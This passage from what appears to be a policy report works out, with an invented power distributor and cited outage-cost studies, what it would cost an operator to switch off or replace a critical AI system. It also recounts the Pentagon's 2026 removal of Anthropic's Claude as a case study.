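The invented distributor's disclosure gives the cost of switching the system off as extra customer-hours without power, plus the wages of 20 staff. An authority deciding whether a faulty system is dangerous enough to switch off needs the whole cost in money, for any length of time the system might stay off.

The switch-off cost of a stop lasting *T* days is the loss over those days on the fallback minus the loss over the same days with the AI system working normally. The subtraction matters because the network has faults either way. At each fault, 500 of the 2,000 customers have no other route and must wait for the repair, whoever does the switching, so their losses cancel out. The switch-off cost includes only the extra hour that the other 1,500 spend waiting for a crew.

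For most functions, an operator can build the difference from a one-off cost and a daily one:

*C*(*T*) = *R* + *T* × (*S* + *E* + *V* + *qX*)

*R* is the one-off cost of reverting to the fallback. The daily costs are extra staff (*S*), lost efficiency (*E*) and extra service failures on an ordinary day (*V*). The last term covers a rare bad event, where *q* is its probability on any one day and *X* is the extra loss if it happens while the fallback is running.

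For the distributor, with every number invented, the terms are:

| Term | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| *R* | Calling in staff and setting the switches to manual | $200,000 |
| *S* | Extra staff | $30,000 a day |
| *E* | Dearer power, bought at short notice without the AI system's load forecast | $40,000 a day |
| *V* | 2 MWh more undelivered electricity, at $10,000 per MWh | $20,000 a day |
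| *q* | Chance of a severe storm | 1 percent a day |
| *X* | 1,200 MWh more undelivered electricity in the storm | $12 million |

Multiplying the customer-hours in the disclosure by the power each customer draws gives the energy in megawatt-hours (MWh). If a customer draws two-thirds of a kilowatt on an ordinary day, 3,000 customer-hours are 2 MWh. In a winter storm, with the heating on, a customer might draw 2.2 kilowatts, and 540,000 customer-hours would be about 1,200 MWh.

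A 30-day stop without a storm costs $200,000 plus 30 × $90,000, or $2.9 million. One storm adds $12 million, raising the total to $14.9 million. With a 1% chance of a storm each day, the expected cost is $2.9 million + 30 × 0.01 × $12 million, or $6.5 million.

The $6.5 million is an average, and the distributor will almost certainly not pay that exact amount. It will probably pay $2.9 million, the cost if there is no storm. But the chance of at least one storm in 30 days is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26 percent, and the cost would then be $14.9 million or more. An authority comparing expected losses should use the average, while someone deciding how many crews to keep on call needs the cost with a storm, so the disclosure should give all three amounts.

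Nearly every term in the estimate depends on the fallback. *Safe fallback regulations for widely deployed AI*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, suggests that regulators require AI providers to keep safer, weaker models ready to take over temporarily. Switching to an older forecasting model would save the distributor much of the $40,000 a day, unless the order to stop also covered that model.

### Costs for an hour, a day, a month and a year

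The same inputs give very different costs per day, depending on how long the stop lasts:

| Length of stop | Without a storm | Average, with storm risk |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | $204,000 | $209,000 |
| One day | $290,000 | $410,000 |
| 30 days | $2.9 million | $6.5 million |
| One year | $33.1 million | $76.9 million |

Dividing the monthly average by 30 gives about $217,000 a day, roughly half the true cost of a one-day stop. Nearly all the cost of a one-hour stop comes from reverting, so an authority could stop the system for a full day as a precautionary check at about twice the cost of stopping it for an hour.

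This invented curve is a straight line after the one-off cost, but real cost curves bend. *Estimates of the Economic Impacts of Long-Duration, Widespread Power Disruptions* (Baik, LaCommare and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost to customers of an island-wide outage in Puerto Rico at $1 billion for one day, $5 billion for 14 days and $29 billion for 30. After the first day, the next 13 days average about $0.3 billion each and the last 16 average $1.5 billion. Scaling up the 14-day figure in proportion would give less than $11 billion for 30 days.

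People cope with a short interruption by postponing activities, and some losses begin only when they can't postpone any longer. Bloomberg's *Why power outages do more economic damage than we think* (2026) reports an analysis by RMI, a clean energy nonprofit. The analysis found that losses such as spoiled food and medicine compound while the grid stays down, and that insurers overlook these losses because they focus on property damage.

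Stopping an AI system is less severe than a blackout, but its daily cost would also change over time. Crews switching by hand would probably get faster in the first two weeks, before fatigue and postponed repairs pushed the cost back up. The operator should therefore estimate the daily cost separately for each duration. The estimate for a year is the least reliable, and the distributor might have a replacement running by then. It is still worth including because it shows how much a faster replacement would be worth.

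### Starting with what the operator knows

The operator's records already contain most of the inputs for *R*, *S* and *E*. Operators usually collect them through a business impact analysis, which firms use to plan for interruptions of any kind. An analyst asks the manager of each function what the firm would lose if that function stopped for an hour, four hours, a day or a week, counting overtime, penalties, backlogs and lost sales. The answers also help to set the maximum tolerable outage.

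An analyst measuring the cost of switching off an AI system has to estimate the cost of running the function on its fallback, not the cost of the function stopping, as is standard. The distributor's power buyers should estimate what they would pay for power if they used last week's load figures instead of the AI system's forecast. They can check the estimate against invoices from before the system was introduced.

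The method is weak because managers know little about losses outside their own department. They tend to assume that everyone else is working normally, and they notice customers' losses only when these lead to complaints or penalties. In the distributor's case, reverting, staff and more expensive power cost $2.3 million over 30 days. Customers bear the other $4.2 million of the average, so an analysis limited to the company's accounts would include only about a third of the cost.

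There is evidence of this gap in other infrastructure. London Economics' *Resilient Time Dissemination*, a study of backup sources for the precise time signals used in air traffic radar, data centers and elsewhere, found signs that users' own financial incentives to buy a backup were too weak to address the wider economic loss from a disruption.

### Putting a price on undelivered electricity

For electricity, the value of lost load fills most of that gap. The Danish Energy Agency's *Et dansk estimat for Value of Lost Load* (2025) gives the EU's legal definition: an estimate, in euros per MWh, of the highest price customers are willing to pay to avoid an outage.

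Customers can't normally pay to avoid a single outage, so economists ask them about hypothetical ones. *ICE Calculator 2.0* (Larsen, 2025) describes the surveys behind the main American tool for estimating outage costs, which Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory maintains. Households read a scenario, such as a two-hour outage that starts without warning at 2 p.m. on a summer weekday, and say whether they would pay a stated price for a backup service. Depending on their answer, they may be asked about a second price. The share of households that accept each price shows how much the service is worth to them. Businesses instead add up their lost production and the cost of restarting, then subtract what they would save on expenses such as wages and fuel.

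Larsen, Carney and Eto (2026), in *ICE Calculator 2*, give results from more than 9,000 usable responses, in 2025 dollars:

| Length of outage | Household, per outage | Household, per MWh | Business, per outage | Business, per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | $10.91 | $5,030 | $3,571 | $100,000 |
| 8 hours | $26.62 | $3,070 | $7,708 | $52,000 |
| 24 hours | $56.66 | $2,180 | $13,878 | $31,000 |

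A longer outage costs more in total but less per MWh, so an operator that applies the per-MWh value for a two-hour outage to a day-long one will overstate businesses' losses about threefold. Only 7.5 percent of the households and 4.0 percent of the businesses sampled gave usable answers, and nobody knows whether the rest care more or less about outages.

Larsen and colleagues also found that advance warning lowers the cost to businesses. An operator shouldn't assume this lower cost merely because it announced that it was switching off its AI system, because customers would know that faults might last longer but not where the next one would occur.

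Values from other places differ widely:

- Britain: £23,271 per MWh, according to NERA's *Study on the Value of Lost Load (VoLL) in Great Britain*, almost unchanged after inflation from a 2011 study.
- Texas: about $35,000 for a one-hour outage, in Brattle's *Value of Lost Load Study for the ERCOT Region* (2024).
- The Netherlands: about €69,000 on average, in Ecorys' *Determining the 'Value of Lost Load' of Electricity in the Netherlands*, but around €20,000 for small and medium industrial firms and more than €100,000 for transport companies.
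- Alberta: roughly $32,000, with a range of $12,000 to $50,000, in Brattle's *Value of Lost Load for Alberta*.

The figures differ partly because of their methods. The Dutch figure measures what customers would pay to avoid an outage, while the British figure measures the compensation they would accept for going through one, which is usually higher. An operator that borrows a figure needs to check which of the two it measures.

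The distributor's $10,000 is low compared with these values. At the American eight-hour values, it would be right for an area where businesses use only about 14 percent of the electricity. Using the Texas value would raise the 30-day average from $6.5 million to $17.0 million with no change in the engineering. That may be too high, since the Texas value is for a one-hour outage and customers in the invented storm wait about six hours on average. Even so, the choice of price affects the estimate here more than any payroll data the distributor could gather.

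NERA questions whether anyone should quote the value per MWh at all. Its survey found that British customers mind a power cut more in winter. But they also use more electricity then, so the value per MWh is lower in winter than in summer. Someone who saw only the values per MWh might schedule a risky stop for January. A value per customer for an outage of a given length avoids this problem, and an operator that records customer-hours already has the data it needs to use one.

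Long outages cause harms that the surveys don't cover. Economic Insight's *Methodology for estimating the costs of long-duration supply interruptions* (2025), written for a distributor in northwest England, notes that the older British value is based on outages of up to four hours, and adds ten further costs for outages longer than twelve hours. In its worked example, a highly vulnerable household with an electric car loses £2,304 when the power is out for five days. The value of lost load accounts for £835 of that, and the rest comes from heating, light and internet, cooking, missed work, spoiled food, the car and the risk to health.

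The American surveys cover outages of up to 24 hours, and Larsen and colleagues caution that they took no account of how many other customers had lost power. Berkeley Lab promoted the calculator with an estimate that a 24-hour outage for every customer in Texas could cost tens of billions of dollars, even though the caution applies to outages that widespread. The calculator is a good fit for two faults a day on a distribution network, but a poor one for a month in which every utility in a region has lost the same AI model.

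### Losses that spread between sectors

When electricity fails, the water company's pumps may stop, and a factory that needs water may stop after them. Input-output models estimate such knock-on losses from national tables showing how much each sector buys from every other. In the version known as the inoperability model, which *Resilience of critical structures, infrastructures and communities* (2022) describes, each sector has a number between 0 and 1 for the share of its normal output it can't deliver. With *c* for the direct damage, *A* for the table of how strongly each sector's failure affects the others and *I* for the identity matrix, the final damage *d* is:

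*d* = *Ad* + *c*, or equivalently *d* = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹*c*

Suppose a fault directly stops 10 percent of an area's electricity. Each point of lost electricity costs the water company half a point of output, and each point of lost water costs the power station a tenth of a point because it needs cooling. Solving the two equations together gives a loss of 10.5 percent for electricity and 5.3 percent for water. (These figures are invented too.)

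The calculation is simple, but the results vary widely. *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input–Output Methods for Natural Hazard‐Induced Power Outage* (Sprintson and Oughton, 2026) estimated the cost of the 2021 Texas blackouts using three models and three measures of the initial shock: households without power, electricity not delivered, and the drop in night-time light seen by satellite. The nine estimates of lost US output ranged from $112 million to $13.0 billion. Most of the spread came from the choice of model, and the highest estimates came from a model that assumes every sector loses the same share of its output as the electricity sector.

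Economists often treat results from input-output models as an upper bound, because the models leave out a factory's ability to use its stocks, switch suppliers or catch up at the weekend. But the estimates can also be too low. Sprintson and Oughton's inoperability model put the storm's knock-on loss in Texas at no more than $130 million, while another team using the same type of model for the same storm got $664 million.

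General-equilibrium models, in which prices can change and buyers can switch to substitutes, deal with part of this. Researchers built the *Power Outage Economics Tool* by asking customers of ComEd, the utility that serves Chicago, how they would respond to a long, widespread outage, and using the answers to calibrate a model of the regional economy. According to RMI, the tool can simulate evacuation, supply-chain disruption and the cost of recovery. The cost of an outage also depends on how much activity is made up later. In the University of Chicago's account of a study of Chile's 2025 blackout, co-author Koichiro Ito explains that some of the activity lost that day could move to later days.

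A single distributor has little use for input-output estimates, since an extra 2 MWh a day will not close a factory in another state. But an authority planning for many operators to lose the same AI model at once needs to know which sectors would fail next, and input-output tables are reasonable evidence for that. Because the totals vary a hundredfold, they shouldn't go into a disclosure as a sum of money unless a second economic model gives a similar figure.

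### Simulating the stop, and asking experts

The distributor can get *V* and *X* more directly by simulating its own network without the AI system. It would simulate every fault from the past five years twice, with its time, place and weather, once using the switching times in the AI system's log and once using five crews who need 90 minutes per fault. The difference in customer-hours is the extra service failure. Sprintson and Oughton cite a similar simulation of Japan's economy after the 2011 earthquake, with and without the power outage, which found that the outage could have caused a loss of ¥2.7 trillion.

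However, the simulation won't account for crews getting lost or tired unless someone programs it to. Five years of records may include only a handful of severe storms, so each will strongly affect the result for *X*. The AI system may also have changed the network. If good forecasts have let the distributor run its lines closer to their limits, crews switching by hand today would have less spare capacity than crews had before the system arrived. The simulation should use today's network, even though the only real records of hand switching come from the old one.

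If there are no records, the operator has to ask people who know the work. It helps to question them separately, to get a low and a high figure before a best guess, and to include a few questions with known answers, which show whose ranges are too narrow. In a large example, the research institute RTI estimated what GPS is worth to the American economy, drawing on nearly 200 experts as well as surveys and economic models. *Analyzing the Importance of the Global Positioning System Throughout the U.S. Economy*, published by the US standards agency (NIST, 2020), put the benefits since the 1980s at about $1.4 trillion, within a range of $903 billion to $1.8 trillion. RTI advised readers to treat this as a rough order of magnitude. It also noted that the effects of losing GPS would depend partly on how quickly industries could revert to the technology they used before it. How quickly the work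 could revert is also what an operator most needs to learn from its experts, but those who have only ever worked with the AI system will be guessing.

### Deaths and injuries

A disclosure should state expected deaths and injuries in numbers of people, on a separate line from monetary costs. An authority that needs a single total can convert them to money using the value of a statistical life, which economists derive from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. This value is useful for comparing safety measures, but a reader who sees only the total can't tell whether it represents a few deaths or a lot of spoiled food.

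The usual sources handle the costs of illness and death badly. Baik and colleagues left most of these costs out of their Puerto Rico estimates, which is one reason they call the estimates lower bounds. Economic Insight included the danger of losing heating, but valued it at £5 a day for a vulnerable household, compared with £112.50 for being unable to cook. The £5 figure may be a fair average, because few such households would have someone fall seriously ill, but it doesn't help whoever has to find those few in time.

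The distributor can make a better estimate from facts already in its disclosure. A severe storm would cut off 90,000 customers who could get power by another route, which is 18 percent of all customers. If the same percentage applies to the 900 customers who use medical equipment at home, about 160 of them would be affected. With five crews, waits would be spread evenly between zero and 12 hours, so about two-thirds of these people, or 108, would wait longer than a four-hour battery lasts. With the AI system, nearly all of them would have power back within minutes.

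The distributor can't estimate how many of the 108 would die, and it shouldn't invent a number. It can send crews to their streets first, or deliver batteries before the stop. It should include the cost of these measures in *R* and disclose how many people would still be at risk.

### If fewer staff can switch, or the neighbors stop too

Suppose a drill shows that only 12 of the 20 staff can switch by hand. In 12-hour shifts, that leaves three crews on duty. They could still handle two faults on an ordinary day, so *V* would stay the same. The staff bill would also stay the same if the distributor kept paying all 20. Without a storm, the 30-day cost would remain $2.9 million.

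In the storm, three crews could handle only two faults an hour while ten arrived. The last customers would wait 24 hours instead of 12, and the average wait would double from six hours to 12. The undelivered electricity would also double, to 2,400 MWh, and the number of people whose medical equipment ran out of battery before power returned would rise from 108 to about 135. The staff shortage would make the outage much worse, but a rehearsal on a quiet afternoon with a couple of staged faults would not reveal it.

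Borrowing eight trained people from the two neighboring distributors would solve the problem, but not if an order stopped the model that all three use. All three would then also be competing for the same short-notice power, which might double the extra cost of buying it to $80,000 a day. In a storm, customers couldn't drive to the next town for food and heat if that town was dark too, so each undelivered MWh might do $15,000 of damage instead of $10,000. On these assumptions, 30 days would cost one distributor:

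| Case | No storm | One storm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first estimated | $2.9 million | $14.9 million | $6.5 million |
| Only 12 staff can switch | $2.9 million | $26.9 million | $10.1 million |
| Neighbors lose the model too | $4.1 million | $22.1 million | $9.5 million |
| Both | $4.1 million | $40.1 million | $14.9 million |

An authority that added up three filings of $6.5 million would expect the order to cost $19.5 million. When the neighbors' problems are included, the average cost rises to $28.5 million, even if every fallback is fully staffed. One storm could also hit all three networks on the same night, at a cost of about $66 million for the month. No operator could calculate these costs alone, so each should give two estimates, one for a stop that affects only itself and one for a stop that affects everyone using the model. The authority could supply the assumptions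 for the second estimate.

### The usual errors

The most common mistake is to report the AI system's whole benefit as the cost of losing it. For example, the UK government's *The economic impact on the UK of a disruption to GNSS* (2023) estimates that satellite navigation and timing are worth £13.6 billion a year to Britain, or about £260 million a week, but that losing them for a week would cost £7.6 billion. The loss is larger because the benefit is measured against a Britain that never adopted the technology and kept its other methods, whereas the real Britain has let those methods decay.

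The gap between the yearly benefit and the cost of an outage differs from one use to another. Tracking emergency vehicles and staff is worth £110 million a year, but a week without it would cost £1,969 million. Finance gains £1.7 million a year and would lose nothing in a week without the signal, because stock exchanges and high-frequency traders have clocks that keep accurate time on their own. An operator that used the yearly benefit as its switch-off cost would underestimate the cost in the first case and overestimate it in the second.

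Even that careful study assumes that existing backup systems would work as planned. An operator whose fallback is untested should add the expected cost of its failure to *R*. If hand switching has a one-in-ten chance of failing to start properly, and a failed start would cost $20 million, the operator should add $2 million. In the distributor's case, that would be ten times the amount already in *R*.

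An estimate based on average days hides seasonal differences in cost. The distributor's 1 percent daily chance of a storm amounts to between three and four storms a year. If they all came in a four-month winter, the daily chance would be 3 percent in winter and zero otherwise. A 30-day stop would then cost $13.7 million on average in winter and $2.9 million in summer, so the disclosure's figure of $6.5 million would be too low in winter and too high in summer. In a real example, NIST estimates that losing GPS would cost the United States about $1 billion a day, but up to 50 percent more if the outage lasted several weeks during spring planting.

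Double counting is harder to spot because each item looks legitimate. If the 20 staff are repair crews already on the payroll, their wages aren't an extra cost, but the repairs they postpone are. Compensation that the distributor pays customers after an outage is a transfer between them, so adding it to the value of lost load counts the same harm twice. The risk grows when an analyst combines methods. Sprintson and Oughton used one model for losses among electricity's suppliers and another for losses among its customers. Both models included the direct loss of electricity, so they had to separate it before adding the results.

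The last error is to treat the switch-off cost as the net cost of a stop. The formula compares the fallback with an AI system that works normally, but an authority considering a stop has reason to think the system isn't working normally. If the distributor's system had a 10 percent chance of switching the wrong lines within 30 days and causing $100 million of damage, a stop that cost $6.5 million would avoid $10 million of expected damage, for an expected net benefit of $3.5 million. The estimate should list the switch-off cost and the expected harm separately, because the operator can calculate the cost in advance, while the chance of harm depends on a fault that nobody has found yet.

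## Estimating the cost and time of moving to another system

In its disclosure, the distributor estimated that switching would take about 12 months, but it left the price blank because neither of the two possible suppliers had given a quote. To fill in the price, the distributor has to record the cost and duration of each step of the move. It needs the durations because every day of waiting may be another day on the fallback.

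### The steps of a switchover

Suppose one supplier has now quoted and the distributor's engineers have estimated the rest. With invented figures, the steps are:

| Step | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a replacement and agreeing a contract | $0.1 million | 2 months |
| Security approval to connect it to the control network | $0.2 million | 6 months |
| Moving data and rebuilding prompts and connections | $1.0 million | 2 months |
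| Testing | $0.4 million | 4 months, starting with the rebuilding |
| Running both systems side by side | $0.2 million | The same 4 months |
| Retraining controllers | $0.3 million | 1 month, during testing |
| Retiring the old system | $0.1 million | After the changeover |

To choose well, the distributor has to try the candidates on its own work, for example by replaying last year's faults and comparing the switching each system proposes. Its security team must approve the chosen system next, because the team won't let an unreviewed system connect to the network that controls the switches. For another operator, the slowest approval might be a safety authority's, which would come after testing.

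Rebuilding is the most expensive part of the move. The distributor has to convert its network maps, load histories and fault records into a format the new system can read. It also has to rewrite its prompts, the standing instructions it gives the model, because two models can respond differently to the same wording. Then engineers reconnect the software that carries sensor readings to the system and switching commands from it.

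While both systems run side by side, the new one receives the same live readings as the old one and proposes switching operations. Only the old one can act, so a mistake by the new one harms nobody.

Retraining has to cover the new system's likely mistakes as well as its screen layout. Controllers who have used an AI system for years know which of its outputs to double-check. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a CSET researcher and former Pentagon official, worried that people would keep checking for the old model's mistakes while the new one made different ones.

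To retire the old system, the distributor cancels its access to the network, archives its logs and ends the contract. If it does this early, it saves a license fee but loses what may be its best fallback when the new system first has serious problems.

### Why the slowest step sets the total

The costs in the table can be summed, but the times can't, because some steps overlap. Choosing, approving and testing the new system must happen in sequence, which takes 2 + 6 + 4 = 12 months, while rebuilding and retraining fit inside the testing period. The distributor would still wait 12 months if the engineers rebuilt everything in one month instead of two, but only nine if the security team took three months instead of six. Project planners call the longest chain of dependent steps the critical path, and the project finishes earlier only if a step on that path gets shorter.

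Testing takes four months because the network has only two faults a day, so 120 days provide 240 real cases. If the new system proposes no dangerous switching in any of them, the distributor can be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below about 1.25 percent. After one month and 60 faults, it could rule out only rates above about 5 percent. These figures assume that faults are independent and alike, which isn't true in a storm. Replaying old faults adds thousands of tests with little effort, but it won't reveal a sensor that reports late or a switch that sticks.

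### What notice is worth

The distributor can choose a replacement and get it approved in advance for $0.3 million. If it also signs a standby contract, it would need about four months to get the replacement working, whenever it decided to switch. The cost of those four months depends on whether the old system is allowed to keep running.

If the distributor may do so, it pays $2.0 million: $1.5 million for integration (rebuilding, testing and retiring the old system), $0.3 million for retraining and $0.2 million for running both systems.

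If the old system must stop at once, the distributor saves that $0.2 million for running the two systems in parallel. But reverting to the fallback costs $200,000, and operating on it for 120 days costs an average of $210,000 a day, the figure from the switch-off estimate. Together these cost $25.4 million, and integration and retraining bring the total to $27.2 million.

| Situation | Days on the fallback | Total still to pay |
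|---|---|---|
| Prepared, four months' notice | 0 | $2.0 million |
| Prepared, two months' notice | 60 | $14.7 million |
| Prepared, no notice | 120 | $27.2 million |
| Unprepared, no notice | 365 | $79.0 million |

The price of the new system matters little compared with the cost of running on the fallback. If the supplier did all the integration for free, the distributor would save $1.5 million, which is less than the cost of eight days on the fallback. An operator negotiating a contract should therefore prioritize a long notice period over a discount. The $0.3 million spent on preparation would pay for itself if the chance of an immediate stop were above about 0.6 percent over the time the preparation stays valid, although that time may be short if the approval covers only one version of the model.

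The cost also depends heavily on the season. If all the storms come in a four-month winter, an immediate stop at the start of winter would cost the prepared distributor $56.0 million, compared with $12.8 million in the storm-free months.

Notice is useful only if the old system is safe enough to keep running. In the earlier example, a faulty system had a 10 percent chance of causing $100 million of damage within 30 days. Over 120 days, that chance would rise to about 34 percent, for an expected loss of $34 million. This is more than the $25.2 million that four months' notice saves, so the distributor should stop the system immediately. With these figures, notice is worth using only if the chance of damage within 30 days is below about 7 percent.

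### How economists infer switching costs

Economists have studied these costs for decades in markets such as banking, telephone service and software. They define a switching cost as the money, effort or benefits a customer must give up to move to another supplier's equally good product. A supplier can raise its price by nearly that amount before the customer leaves. Suppliers that expect this may offer a low price at the start and recover the money later.

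Economists can rarely observe switching costs directly, so they infer them from what customers do. Suppose an operator pays $1.2 million a year under a contract with three years left, and an equally good rival would charge $0.8 million a year. If the operator stays, it presumably expects switching to cost more than the $1.2 million it would save over the three years. If a similar operator switches to save $0.7 million a year over the same period, its switching cost is presumably below $2.1 million.

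Customers may also stay because they like the product or have never considered another. To separate these reasons, researchers compare existing customers with new ones, who have nothing to switch from. They also study rule changes that made moving easier, such as those that let people keep their telephone number when they change providers.

These methods would give a poor figure for a dependence disclosure because they rely mostly on data from customers who moved when it suited them, and they count only what those customers paid themselves. For the distributor, the estimate might be about $2.0 million. It would leave out the cost of an immediate stop, most of which falls on the distributor's customers.

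### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

The best-documented forced move away from an AI model is the Pentagon's 2026 order that its staff and contractors remove Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that the order followed a dispute over how the Pentagon could use Claude. Anthropic sought to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes".

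Claude was hard to remove because people had built so much around it. Until early 2026 it was the only large language model publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks, where it mainly sifted and summarized intelligence reports. It was also part of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that supports intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. CNA's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* reports that Maven used prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Palantir would have to replace Claude with another model and rebuild parts of the software.

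Senior defense officials seem to have realized late how indispensable Anthropic was, a moment described in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026). Military Times reports that the Pentagon told contractors to assess and report their reliance on Anthropic's products. This was in effect a demand for dependence disclosures, but it came after the decision to stop using those products.

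In a memo signed on March 6, Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, gave commanders 180 days, which ended on September 2. Accounts differ on when the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Military Times dates the designation to March 3, while CBS News dates it to March 5, the day the Pentagon formally notified the company, according to Scientific American. Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026) covered the announcement on February 27. Counting from that date would move the deadline only a week earlier, to August 26.

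Only Davies could grant exemptions. She would consider them only for mission-critical work that directly supported national security operations and "where no viable alternative exists". The requesting unit also had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. Contractors had to certify their compliance by the same deadline. In Newsmax's *Pentagon Opens Door to Anthropic Use Beyond 6-Month Phaseout* (2026), the government-contracts lawyer Franklin Turner predicted "a flurry of waiver requests", partly because vendors would struggle to prove that nothing from Anthropic remained in their supply chains.

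Forecasts of the time and disruption involved varied widely. Heise online's *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready* reported that officials expected the work to take more than a month. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, expected to meet the deadline with minimal disruption. He explained in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO ‘pretty confident’ about life after Anthropic* that workflows were proving very similar across the leading models. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, told Military Times that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

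Someone close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping the models was simple. The slow parts were the security reviews, removing each integration separately and relearning how a model behaves. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months".

Choosing a replacement also took months. The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026) reports that trials with 25 "power users" began at the start of March and were still running on May 25. Martin's *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (2026) reported on May 1 that the Pentagon had signed agreements with seven companies to put their AI on its classified networks, so testing and contracting evidently overlapped.

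Meanwhile, some staff went back to tools such as Microsoft Excel to search large datasets, which Claude had been doing. Others delayed the replacement. Military Times found people "slow-rolling" it because they were still building workflows with Claude, and a chief information officer at one federal agency was betting that the two sides would settle before the deadline. Claude stayed in use during the war with Iran. For most of the period, then, the Pentagon had an old system that could keep running, as the distributor does in its $2.0 million case.

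On September 10, eight days after the deadline, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the work on classified systems had moved. He said Maven had moved "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). An appeals court upheld the designation two to one on September 25 (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). After the ruling, a Pentagon spokesperson told MeriTalk that use of Anthropic's AI had stopped (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*).

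Nobody quoted in these accounts gave the exact day the removal ended. MeriTalk says it ended eight months after the designation, which would be late October at the earliest. But Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, reports that Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, declared the replacement complete on October 11. If a tenth of the classified work was still on Claude on September 10 and none was by October 11, the removal took 188 to 219 days from the memo. It therefore finished 8 to 39 days late, except for any exempted work.

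Saunders's estimate was therefore too long for this move as a whole, and Michael's was close. The disruption is harder to judge. Sankar said the move had no operational impact, but Palantir sells the ability to switch models, and the staff using Excel had a different experience. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude. In March, a contractor had complained that Grok, another replacement, often gave inconsistent answers to the same query.

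### What carries over to a civilian utility

The case is good evidence that a very large organization can replace a widely used model in six to seven months if the old model keeps running and several suppliers want the work. Many utilities would have neither advantage. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the blacklisting, but a small water company can't expect suppliers to respond that quickly, especially if every other water company is leaving the same model that week.

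Approval is probably the biggest difference. The Pentagon set the deadline and controlled the reviews, so it could assign its own staff to the slowest step. A distributor that needs a regulator's consent can ask the regulator to move faster but can't assign staff to the review. But few utilities have classified networks, so some would face a lighter security review than the Pentagon's.

The type of work Claude did also made the move easier. Kahn described it as more like a chatbot on top of existing software than a free-roaming agent, with no connection to anything that could fire a weapon. An analyst who gets a bad summary from a new model can still read the original reports. The distributor's AI system operates switches without prior approval, so the distributor has reason to test a replacement for longer than the Pentagon would test a summarizing tool.

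The public accounts give times but hardly any costs, so we can't use them to check the distributor's $2.0 million figure. They do show that replacing a system can take longer than stopping its use. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reports that ten companies backed by one investment firm, J2 Ventures, had pulled back from using Claude for defense work within about a week of the ban but were still replacing it. A utility that reported only how fast it could stop using a system would leave out the harder task of replacing it.

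Michael told reporters in September that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever happened with Anthropic. A utility could prepare for a dispute by getting a second supplier approved while the first is working well.

### Whether AI coding tools have made migration cheap

AI coding tools could plausibly rewrite prompts and connections in a fraction of the time that engineers need, but this would only slightly reduce the total cost of an immediate stop. If such tools cut the distributor's $1.0 million rebuilding cost by 80 percent, a planned move would cost $1.2 million instead of $2.0 million. After an immediate stop, the total would fall from $27.2 million to $26.4 million, or about 3 percent, because the distributor would still need 120 days to see 240 faults.

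Coding tools may also help with other steps, such as writing test cases and drafting documents for the security team. Reviewers still have to read those documents, and they have more to check when an operator changes more code. The tools also cannot teach controllers which of the new system's recommendations to distrust.

An operator may also lose its coding tool at the same time as the model it has to replace. Pentagon developers lost Claude Code under the same order that required them to replace Claude, so they couldn't officially use the tool that had built many of their workflows to rebuild them. An operator that expects to rebuild quickly should check that its coding tool doesn't rely on the model it would be leaving.

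Low rebuilding costs are probably most useful before anything goes wrong. If the distributor can keep a second set of prompts and connections working at little cost, it can test a standby system all year and finish much of the four months' work before a stop.

### What makes an exit plan credible

An exit plan describes how an operator would leave its supplier. A "yes" in the EU bank register isn't enough to make one credible. A reader should believe a plan if it shows that:

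- the operator has run its own data through a named replacement, which doesn't rely on the same model or cloud as the system it would replace
- the contract lets the operator take its data, prompts and logs in a format that another system can read
- the supplier must continue the service for as long as the critical path lasts, which for an unprepared distributor is 12 months
- each duration comes from a past project or from whoever grants the approval
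- the fallback can last until the replacement is ready

Plans probably fail most often on the last point, because one team plans for manual operation and another plans the replacement. The emergency team knows that 20 staff can switch by hand for perhaps 60 days before fatigue and postponed repairs become serious. The purchasing team knows that a replacement takes 120 days. Unless someone compares the two figures, nobody notices the 60-day gap, and the distributor can't cover it by hiring at short notice if new crews need months of training.

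A notice clause also binds only the supplier. It gives the distributor no protection if an authority orders an immediate stop, and little if the supplier goes bankrupt. The plan should therefore give the cost of moving with full notice and with none, and state how the distributor would pay the larger amount.

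## Checking the estimates against drills, outages and forced removals

The distributor's $6.5 million estimate for a 30-day stop depends on a few quantities the distributor can measure, mainly how quickly staff take over, how many crews turn up and how long each crew spends on a fault. The best time to start measuring is before deployment, while crews still switch by hand every day. Timing a few hundred of those jobs takes little effort and gives a baseline for the manual fallback. During the AI system's trial period, the distributor can also turn it off for a week and see whether crews match their earlier times.

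Those measurements go out of date once the crews stop switching. After that, the distributor has to rely on drills, outages that happen anyway, and what happened to other organizations that lost an AI system.

### Running a switch-off drill

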